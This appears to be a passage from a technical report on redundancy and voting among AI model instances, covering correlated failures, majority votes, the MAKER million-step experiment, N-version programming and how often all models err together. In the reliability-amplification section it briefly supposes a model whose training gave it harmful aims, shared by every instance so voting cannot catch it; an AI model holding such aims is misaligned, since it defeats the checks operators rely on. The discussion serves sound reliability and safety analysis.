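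If the fleet's failures were as closely connected as these, the two-instance design would leave roughly 1,600 to 3,300 joint failures a year, against a budget of one. That assumption is very uncertain, because an operator can't determine from tests on which models fail a third or more of the tasks whether rare failures come mostly from chance variation between runs or from inputs on which every run fails.

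The operator can estimate the correlation, ρ, by running each failed task again with exactly the same input. When failures are rare, ρ is almost equal to the share of these replays that fail. A hundred replays are plenty to distinguish a correlation of 0.9 from one of 0.1. But showing that the correlation is low enough for the budget would take about 17,000 different failed tasks, all of which succeed on replay, and the fleet needs nearly five years to produce that many failures.

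### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Numerical estimates are more informative than pass/fail results, because they show how far each run missed and in which direction. A pass/fail result doesn't show whether two runs made the same mistake.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They asked each model each question about 350 times and measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 10 million has an error of 1 if the truth is 1 million.

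Each error has a part that repeats and a part that varies. Suppose a model's estimates for that last question range from 5 million to 20 million and centre on 10 million. The tenfold excess is *bias*: it appears in the average however many runs the operator takes. The scatter around 10 million is *variance*, and it shrinks as the operator averages more runs. Over a set of questions, the expected squared error of an average of N runs is

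μ² + A + B/N

where μ is the model's overall bias, A measures how much its bias differs from question to question, and B is its average variance on a single question. Only the last term depends on N. The correlation between two runs is A/(A + B).

For the median model this correlation was 0.906, so 30 runs are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906), or 1.10, independent runs. Averaging 30 runs reduced a model's typical error by 1.7% at the median and 5.4% at most. If the runs had been free of bias on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%. The effective number of instances is the right measure here because the team's answer is an average and is judged by its squared error.

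Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted the average error for each question, the remaining errors of two runs were almost uncorrelated, at between −0.01 and 0.03. Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes this kind of independence. But some models had run with two versions of the prompt, and for one of these models, Qwen3-8B, the remaining errors correlated at 0.65 until Fortuna and Bertalanič also adjusted for differences between batches of runs. A fleet whose instances all have the same prompt would also share the part of the error that this adjustment removed.

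Making the runs more varied did little to reduce error. In four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the team's error by about 1% at most. Two rounds of debate, in which agents read one another's answers and revised their own, cut the spread within teams of five by 93% but left the repeated error practically unchanged. Agreement after a discussion therefore gives an operator little extra reason to trust the instances. Agents that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much as those that debated.

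Averaging helped more where variance made up a larger part of the error. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the correlation was 0.76, and averaging 30 runs reduced one model's error by 21.7%. Fifteen questions are too few to support a general conclusion. The main results are also limited in scope because the largest model had 72 billion weights and the researchers switched off the extended reasoning that some of the models offer.

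### Task length and model size

Longer work seems to increase the share of a model's error that varies between runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming and safety, usually repeating each question at least 30 times. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning and the number of actions it took.

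Harder questions also take longer, so length may not be the cause. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion, citing the main experiment's grouping of questions by average reasoning length. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping also selects for difficulty, so they also compared long and short runs of the same question. The longer runs had a larger share of variance but about the same accuracy, which is some evidence that length itself matters.

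Task length is still a poor predictor of how often instances in a particular fleet will fail together. *DMAIC-Bench* and *CUA-SWE* both test tasks with many steps, yet GPT-6 Astra's runs correlate at about 0.91 on one and 0.63 on the other.

The effect of model size on the share of error that repeats from run to run depends on how hard the question is. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights on a general-knowledge test, and the larger models made smaller errors overall. On easy questions, variance shrank faster than bias as models grew, so a greater share of the remaining error repeated. On the hardest questions, the share due to variance stayed level or rose, though that trend is noisy. If the easy-question result extends to real fleets, an operator who moves routine tasks to a larger model can expect fewer failures, but a second instance will catch a smaller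 share of them.

The share of variance also doesn't measure the size of the error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* gives the example of a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth, which has a very high share of variance although it hardly errs. The objection concerns the "Hot Mess" paper's conclusions about AI systems with harmful goals, but it also applies to redundancy. More runs can't reduce the error below the bias, so the operator needs to know how large the bias is. A longer task could have both a larger share of variance and more bias than a short one.

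### Hard tasks and shared weights

Different models often fail on the same tasks too. Some of the overlap between two instances' failures might therefore have little to do with their shared weights, because almost any model would fail on those tasks.

Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, concludes that the shared difficulty of questions can explain most of the failures that models have in common. In past results from 395 models on 27,842 test questions, the typical pair of models had an agreement beyond chance of 0.498, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Zinner then used a statistical method from educational testing to adjust for how hard each question is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. After this adjustment, the typical correlation between two models' failures was −0.018. In a new test with ten models and 1,500 questions, a small dependence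 of 0.068 remained.

The research site Future Shock published the study, which is not peer reviewed. Only 3,253 of 77,815 possible pairs of models had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and outsiders can't repeat every analysis from the published data. Even so, the main result is plausible and fits the other two studies. In the three-worker experiment, replacing Mistral Small with Gemma in one position still left an overlap of about 64%. In the Fermi study, runs of different models correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.91 for runs of the same model. If the models' errors are of similar size, this means roughly 59% of the variation in error is common to different models, 32% is specific to the model and 9% changes from run to run.

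However, the result gives an operator no reason to trust redundancy more. Zinner compared different models, not instances of the same one, and the adjustment removes the effect of shared difficulty, which is what makes redundancy fail. If two instances always fail on the same hard tasks and always succeed on the rest, no correlation remains after adjusting for which tasks are hard for that model, but the second instance is still useless as a backup. The Fermi study found almost exactly this pattern, with nearly uncorrelated errors on each question and 30 runs worth little more than one.

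The method also estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If most models learned the same false claim from the same web pages, they would all get a question about it wrong, and the method would classify it as hard. A low correlation after the adjustment therefore can't show that shared training data are harmless. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their correlations are ambiguous in the same way, since similar training text, the wording of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce them. They checked the answer key and flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly wrong, too few to explain most of the shared error.

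If a task is hard only for the fleet's own model, an instance of another model may succeed, or the operator can change the prompt or retrain the model. If the task is hard for every model, the operator has to change the task, for example by supplying missing information, or give it to a person. The Fermi study suggests that changing models may achieve little when most of the error is shared across models. Teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams that each used only one of those models. None of the 4,928 mixtures examined was significantly better than a team made up entirely of the most accurate model.

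To find out which remedy applies, the operator can extend the replay test to a second model. If a task usually succeeds when the same model retries it, the original failure was probably due to chance. If it keeps failing on the fleet's model but succeeds on the second, the fleet's model has a weakness. If it keeps failing on both, the operator should inspect the input before deciding that the task is hard, because a wrong document or a contradictory instruction can make models fail at a task they would otherwise complete. In one of Zinner's tests, a severe conflict between instructions increased joint failures 4.3-fold. Rerunning the task with a corrected input shows whether the input was at fault.

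## Repeating a task and voting among instances of one model

Running a task several times on the same model and taking a vote is the simplest form of redundancy. Voting corrects errors that vary from run to run, so its value depends heavily on the task. One system used voting to complete more than a million consecutive steps of a puzzle without a mistake, but the same kind of vote failed within 200 steps on another puzzle.

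### From several answers to one

Language models often do better on reasoning problems if they write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) added a vote:

1. Prompt the model to reason step by step.
2. Sample several lines of reasoning, with enough randomness that they differ.
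3. Ignore the reasoning and take the final answer that occurs most often.

The method relies on a hard problem having several valid routes to one right answer, while faulty routes tend to lead to different answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), sampling 40 answers per problem raised the score of PaLM-540B, an early Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems.

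The right answer can win a vote without a majority. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that, as the number of independent runs grows, the right answer almost surely wins if it is more likely than each wrong answer, and almost surely loses if any wrong answer is more likely. For example, if a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, and the right answer wins a vote among 100 runs more than 99% of the time. If 40% of the runs instead give the same wrong answer, adding runs makes the vote more likely to choose that answer. Halving the right answer's lead means that the operator needs about four times as many runs for the same reliability.

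Slips in reasoning tend to differ from run to run, while a missing fact tends to produce the same kind of error in every run. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) rely on this distinction in *Beyond Exponential Decay* but concede that they have no quantitative test for telling the two apart in advance.

On some tasks, a model's runs agree so often that voting among them changes little. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models emulated the choices of individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. For the group that the models represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one.

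### Accepting an answer or escalating it

The operator can accept the most common answer or pass close votes to a person. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) contains a simple model of this choice. Nine instances each give a yes-or-no verdict. On a fraction q of tasks, a shared failure raises each instance's chance of error from p to r. The instances otherwise err independently, so Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the majority is wrong for any split of the votes. The table uses the illustrative values q = 1%, p = 10% and r = 80%.

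| Split of the votes | Share of tasks | Chance that the majority is wrong | The same if q were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 38.5% | 1 in 290 | 1 in 390 million |
| 8–1 | 38.7% | 1 in 130 | 1 in 4.8 million |
| 7–2 | 17.3% | 1 in 57 | 1 in 59,000 |
| 6–3 | 4.6% | 1 in 25 | 1 in 730 |
| 5–4 | 0.9% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 |

A simple majority of the nine instances is wrong on 1.07% of tasks. Sending the 5–4 and 6–3 votes to a person escalates 5.5% of tasks and lowers the share of wrong results to 0.74%. Requiring a unanimous vote escalates 61.5% of tasks and still releases a wrong result on 0.13%. Close votes are a good warning of ordinary errors, but in 74% of the shared failures at least seven instances give the same wrong verdict. A unanimous vote is therefore far weaker evidence than it appears, even though shared failures are rare.

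The operator should also keep the vote counts. If three supervisor programs each collect three votes and report only which side won, four wrong votes out of nine are enough to make the final decision wrong if two fall in each of two groups. Reporting the counts prevents this and adds only one bit per message.

### A million steps without an error

Small error rates add up over long tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested a remedy on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that got about one move in 450 wrong in preliminary tests. At that rate it would make about 2,300 errors over the whole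 puzzle. Their system, MAKER, made none. It has three parts:

1. **Single steps.** Each call to the model produces one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns its move and the new position, which goes into the next call.
2. **Voting.** The system samples answers until one of them has k more votes than any other.
3. **Discarding.** The system throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and samples another.

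To find the lead k that a task needs, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all wrong answers are the same. Let p be the chance of a right answer, with p above one half. Every sequence of votes in which the right answer wins has k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping right and wrong gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as large. The right answer therefore wins with probability

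1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For all s steps to be right with probability t, the required lead is

k = ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p), rounded up.

The required vote lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the task's length, s. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 450 times less likely, so k has to rise by one only when the task becomes about 450 times as long.

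| Required lead k | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,307 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

The researchers wanted at least a 95% chance of success, so they set k to 3. The expected cost is about csk/(v(2p − 1)), where c is the cost of one answer and v is the share of answers that the system doesn't discard. Before any discards, this comes to about 3.2 million calls. Meyerson and colleagues projected the cost for eight models, including these four:

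| Model | Wrong moves | Required lead | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |

The most accurate of the four models is not the cheapest to make reliable. GPT-4.1 mini was chosen over gpt-oss-20B only because its provider's service was more dependable.

Asking for only one move per call keeps the cost down. If one call produced many moves, two answers would match only if every move did, so matches would become rare. By the paper's formula, calls of 10,000 moves each would cost more than two billion times as much, even if the error rate per move stayed the same.

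Repeating a task and voting on the answer depends on errors differing between runs. In a preliminary test, the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 positions, and no position produced an error both times. Each run would have had about 22 errors, so if more than about 13% of them were bound to recur, at least one would very likely have appeared in both runs. For two instances of Mistral Small on retail and finance tasks, the share of errors that recurred was 92%.

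Errors did coincide on a few moves in the full run. If errors were independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The number was much higher when the researchers counted overlong answers and used a program that repaired badly formatted ones. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers removed some of the coinciding errors, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

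One move needed 18 votes. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top. Two groups of wrong answers made the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the system counted their votes separately. If it had compared only the moves, the two groups would have counted as one larger group competing with the right answer.

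If the 1,000-instance fleet's tasks behaved like these moves, its operator could meet the budget easily. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and a lead of two votes, the fleet would have about 0.4 failures a year, and further votes would settle the disagreements that a two-instance design sends to a person. But several features of the puzzle suit the method unusually well:

- Each position has exactly one right move under the given strategy, so a program can compare answers by exact match.
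- The previous move and the position of the disks contain everything that the next call needs to know about the past.
- Nearly all moves are about equally hard.
- The researchers know every right answer, so they could measure the error rate before the run.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program also solves the puzzle. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out a very long plan. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, also describes MAKER as executing a known plan and lists planning as a next step. In a preliminary experiment, a version of MAKER that decided for itself how to split up the problem scored 100% on multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95% on multiplying two six-digit numbers.

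### A less regular puzzle

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested single-step calls with voting on the puzzle Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue checkers on a row of 2n + 1 cells swap sides by sliding and jumping. Solving it takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy, asked for one move per call and required a lead of three votes to accept a move. The last column gives results for their own method, LEAD.

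| Checkers per side | Moves | Solved without voting | Solved with a lead of three | Solved with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Most moves had an error rate close to zero, but on a few the model failed more than half the time, usually with the same wrong answer. One such move is enough to ruin the run, however many votes the system takes. A typical error was to lose one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. On the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move of the puzzles that Pushkin and Abbé tested. They suspect that the disks are easier to copy because each has its own number, and suggest numbering the checkers too. They didn't test this, but operators should look for remedies of this sort, which make the hard step easier for every instance.

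LEAD instead varies the position from which the model starts predicting a hard move. The model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and each prediction of the next move counts as a vote. In a puzzle with 15 checkers per side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started at that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. LEAD uses about four to five times as many tokens as ordinary voting.

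To save money, LEAD looks ahead only when a first round of votes is not unanimous. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers per side, the first-round votes were unanimous for wrong moves so often that the method would almost never have solved the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had to enlarge that round from 17 votes to 70 before enough hard moves produced a dissenting vote. An operator who escalates only disagreements can likewise miss errors that every instance makes.

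### Voters with different reasoning strategies

If instances fail together because they reason alike, the operator could try giving them different instructions. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested this in AIMO 3, the third round of an AI competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The system ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, up to eight times on each problem and took a majority vote that gave confident attempts more weight. Some attempts used the standard prompt, while others were told to begin with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first.

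| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt only | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| 5 standard, 3 alternative | 40 |
| 3 standard, 5 alternative | 40 |
| 2 of each type | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Working backwards only | 39 |
| Classification only | 36 |

The scores are too noisy to support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity makes the results worse. Each mixture ran only once, the standard version's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and the three mixtures averaged 39.3, the same as the standard version. The experiment does make a large benefit from diversity unlikely.

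His explanation has two parts. One is that the alternative prompts are weaker, so each voter who uses them is less accurate. This is plausible, since they averaged 37.3 problems when used alone. The other is that the randomness of sampling already makes the errors of different attempts almost independent, which leaves little for different prompts to improve. His evidence for this is a correlation that he calculates for each problem from the number of right votes v among N attempts:

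[v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²] / [(v/N)(1 − v/N)]

This expression equals −1/(N − 1) whatever v is. It is always −0.143 for eight attempts and −0.5 for three, the values he reports. The calculation also leaves out every problem on which all attempts succeeded or all failed, where a shared cause would be most visible. The study therefore doesn't show whether the errors were correlated.

Its other results are more useful to an operator. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b reduced the number of problems solved by eight, a larger drop than any change of prompt caused. Adding votes also lowered the score when the total computing time was fixed. The smaller model averaged 31 problems with eight attempts but solved only 26 with 32 attempts, because each attempt had less time.

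Data from the competition's organisers suggest that gpt-oss-120b finds the right answer at least once in 20 attempts on about 45.5 problems, six more than the average voted score. Some of that difference comes from having 20 attempts instead of eight. The rest comes from problems where the right answer was among the attempts but lost the vote, so a better way of choosing could recover it.

### Reliability amplification

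In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out a more ambitious use of repetition, which he called reliability amplification. He was considering how to build a strong system from many weaker agents. Combining agents adds up their risks: if a decision needs ten agents and each has a 1% chance of behaving badly, about 10% of decisions go wrong. He wanted a procedure that would turn a small failure probability ε into a much smaller one, ideally of the order of ε². His proposal for a single decision was:

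1. Draw three agents and let them discuss the problem.
2. Have each agent propose an action.
3. Let every agent approve as many of the proposals as it likes, and choose at random among those with the most approvals.

The procedure fails if at least two of the three agents are bad, which has a probability of about 3ε². The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. If the other two can't recognise a bad proposal, it wins a third of the time, and the failure probability is back to about ε. If they always recognise it, the failure probability is only about 3ε². With ε at 1 in 10,000, the 1,000-instance fleet would then have 1.1 failures a year, just over the budget, instead of 3,650.

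Voting roughly squares a small probability of error, which can more than make up for the risk added by combining agents. Ten agents with an ε of 1 in 10,000 produce a bad decision about once in 1,000, and a vote among three such groups could reduce that to 3 in a million. In principle, a designer could keep alternating between combining and voting to build a system that is both stronger and more reliable.

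The procedure only works if good agents can agree on one acceptable answer. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, and an agent that picks among the 100 at random. If good agents can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can distinguish the bad answer from the rest or reduce the failure probability below 1%. MAKER avoids this problem because each position has one right move. Operators can often get closer to a single right answer by having instances vote on the decision, such as the amount of a refund, rather than on the wording of the reply.

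Tasks with several steps also require the agents to agree on a plan that all of them can use. If they adopt a first action that makes sense only as part of one agent's private plan, the others can't carry on when that agent fails. Christiano also assumes that the agents have similar abilities, as instances of one model do, because a much more capable bad agent could sway the discussion.

Instances of one model don't generally fail independently of each other, which is a condition for voting to work. On inputs where a single instance fails more often than it succeeds, voting makes failure more likely. Christiano's argument therefore requires the probability of failure to be small on every input. He treats inputs that reliably cause failure as a separate problem, called security amplification.

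The failure may also lie in the weights. Suppose ε is the chance that training has produced a model with harmful aims. Training happens once, before the operator starts any instance, so three instances either all have those aims or none do. The probability that all three have them is therefore ε, and voting among them cannot reduce it.

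## Voting among different models

Instances of one model share any failure that lies in the weights, so the operator might collect votes from different models instead. Software engineers tried the same remedy decades ago with *N-version programming*, the scheme that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, which takes a vote among programs written by separate teams. In experiments with both human programmers and AI models, voting usually beat the average member, but it helped far less than it would have if failures were independent, and it often failed to beat the best member.

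### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. All of them used the same specification, which the researchers had revised to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the study. The researchers then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the output with that of a reference program.

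The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of tests, and the average one failed on 7 tests in 10,000. If their failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, this happened on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

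About half of the faults involved two or more programs, by their preliminary count. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test where the second did.

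In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated from the same data that a majority of three versions still failed 19 times less often, on average, than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been about 640-fold.

Supporters of N-version programming blamed the result on how the students had worked. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA experiment with 20 versions and a method close to the one the critics favoured had also ruled out independent failures. An objection from another critic, Mark Joseph, matters more for a fleet. He argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no result has failed too. That is true of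 a missile defence program, which must act within seconds. But a refund can wait for a person, so if the operator stops the task whenever the votes differ, only matching errors count against the budget for uncaught failures.

### AI models as programmers

AI models have made it cheap to write several versions of a program. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 problems from programming contests. Each model wrote five solutions for every combination of five programming languages and three prompts, or 900 programs per problem across all the models. One prompt asked for the program directly, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They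 ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem and simulated majority votes among three or five programs.

To separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the voters, they calculated *redundancy effectiveness*:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

A value of 1 means that the vote did as well as independence would allow. At 0 it did no better than its average member, and it can also do worse. Across all combinations the value was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. The vote among five raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independence would have raised it to roughly 0.95. (These levels need some caution, because by the paper's other counts only 68% of the retained programs passed every test.)

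| What the programs had in common or varied | Three programs, all the same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, all the same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and with three programs it helped for all twelve models. The figures may understate the benefit, since a group counted as mixed if even one of its programs came from another model. Results depended heavily on which models were paired. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five, while one pair of weak models had a negative value with five.

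However, an operator can use the best member rather than an average one. GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98, slightly higher than the 0.97 reached by the most reliable pairing, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS.

Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures coincide more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Their score for coinciding failures, which is 0 under independence, averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But the score equals the correlation between two programs' failures multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. There were 10 ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, so the implied correlations are roughly 0.68 and 0.77, which differ much less than the scores do.

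Tests can also make failures look more varied than they are. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of looking only at overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its values were arranged. An operator who sees two models fail on different inputs should check whether the errors have the same cause before relying on that difference. It is uncertain how far the study's numbers apply to a fleet, because the study left out the largest models and contest problems are unusually well specified.

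### When every model is wrong

If every model in a pool answers a question wrongly, no way of choosing among their answers can give the right one. The share of questions on which this happens, the *all-wrong rate*, therefore limits every voting rule and every program that picks a model for each question. Such methods can raise accuracy above that of the best single model by at most that model's error rate minus the all-wrong rate. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-wrong rate for up to 67 models.

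| Test | Models | Questions | Best model right | All models wrong | Most that choosing could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 5.2% | 11.2 points |
| Programming contests | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 7.9% | 9.6 points |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0% | 15.4 points |

The science result looks the most promising but probably depends on luck. Fifty-two models that guessed at random among four options would all miss a question only about three times in ten million, and a lone lucky guess can't win a vote. Chen put 79 of the science questions again without the options. Every model was then wrong on ten of them, compared with none in multiple-choice form. (A panel of five AI models graded the free answers, so some grades may be mistaken.)

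Getting near the limit is hard in practice. Chen tested four programs that choose which of 15 models should answer each question, using an easier set of questions. The best program achieved 9% of the possible gain, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Another, which used GPT-5 mini to choose, sent every question to the model with the best overall record.

In a pool of three or more models, the average error correlation between pairs can't determine how often all the models are wrong on the same question, though operators often judge pools by it. In the example below, models A, B and C answer four questions, and the table lists which models are wrong on each.

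| Question | Pool 1 | Pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, C |
| 3 | B | B, C |
| 4 | C | none |

In both pools, every model is wrong on two questions, and every pair is wrong together on one. Independent errors would overlap this often, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. But the all-wrong rate is 25% in the first pool and 0% in the second. A low all-wrong rate also doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote, since the majority is wrong on one question in the first pool and on three in the second.

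For real models, pairwise correlation underestimated how often every model is wrong. Chen put the correlations measured on MATH-500 into the bell-curve model of shared and private disturbances, which predicted an all-wrong rate of 2.1%. The observed rate was 2.5 times as high. The prediction was accurate for pairs but grew steadily worse as the pool grew. Giving each pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The likely reason is a small set of questions that every model gets wrong, which act like the shared causes in the beta-factor model. The 2.5 ratio is based on only 17 such questions, so the true ratio could plausibly be between 1.7 and 3.4.

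The ratio also depends on using the right correlation. The bell-curve model needs the correlation (0.78) between the hidden scores that decide each answer. An earlier version of Chen's analysis instead used the correlation (0.53) between right-or-wrong results, which gave a ratio of 32.

If the 1,000-instance fleet had to release one of its models' answers on every task, its budget would require that all the models be wrong on fewer than one task in 36.5 million. If it instead stops whenever the answers differ, only matching wrong answers count against the budget. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

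- Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the average pair did so 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%.
- Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%. Random choice would give 13%.

Comparing two answers would therefore have missed about half of these joint failures. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. On the Stanford data, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would be expected to agree on about 74% of the questions they both missed. Having the same developer added 2 points on the Stanford data and 7 on the Hugging Face data. Accurate models still err together less often overall, because they make fewer errors. The questions they miss may be those with one especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

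Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures coincide less with those of other models. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding, but the two studies measured different things. Nogueira and colleagues recorded which tests a program fails, while Kim and colleagues recorded whether two wrong answers match. An operator who stops tasks when models disagree needs both figures for the models being used, and can't reliably infer them from who developed the models. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

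### Strong and weak voters

A majority vote counts a weak model's answer as much as a strong one's. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model on a hard test and 2 points less accurate on an easier one.

A simple calculation shows when a vote can help. Let A be the best of three models, and count the vote as wrong if at least two of them are wrong. The vote corrects A when A alone is wrong, and it overrules A when A alone is right. It is better than A only if the first happens more often. If the models fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, this requires

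a/(1 − a) > b/(1 − b) × c/(1 − c)

If models B and C each fail on 10% of tasks and all failures are independent, a majority vote among A, B and C is more reliable than A alone only if A fails on more than 1.2% of tasks. When failures are not independent, the operator can use past records to count the tasks where only A failed and the tasks where only B and C failed. The vote helps if the first count is larger.

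The three models in the hazard-code study by Tunctürk and colleagues failed at very different rates. On chemicals with several codes, GPT-5 mini never failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 10% of runs, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed on 43%. By the formula, a vote among all three would be more reliable than GPT-5 mini alone only if GPT-5 mini failed on more than 7.8% of runs.

The researchers estimated failure probabilities for a workload in which 80% of the chemicals have several codes. The ranges below come from trying many prior assumptions in a Bayesian analysis.

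| Arrangement | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9–37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models' separate results | 3.6–6.2% |
| Vote, from its observed results | 1.2–5.0% |
| Vote, calculated with a voting step that fails on 5% of tasks | 8.3–10.8% |

The vote protected well against the weakest model and overcame 36 of the 37 failures by single models, but it didn't clearly beat GPT-5 mini. The calculated range is worse than the observed one mainly because the calculation assumes that Gemini and Qwen sometimes fail on the same run, which never happened in the tests.

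The study covered nine chemicals, too few to settle the ranking. The researchers chose them without sampling. Ten runs on one chemical also provide much less evidence than runs on ten chemicals. When the researchers counted each chemical once, the range for GPT-5 mini widened to 0.4–33.5% and the range for the vote to 4.8–40.7%. The models may also have known some of the classifications from training, in which case the test partly measured memory.

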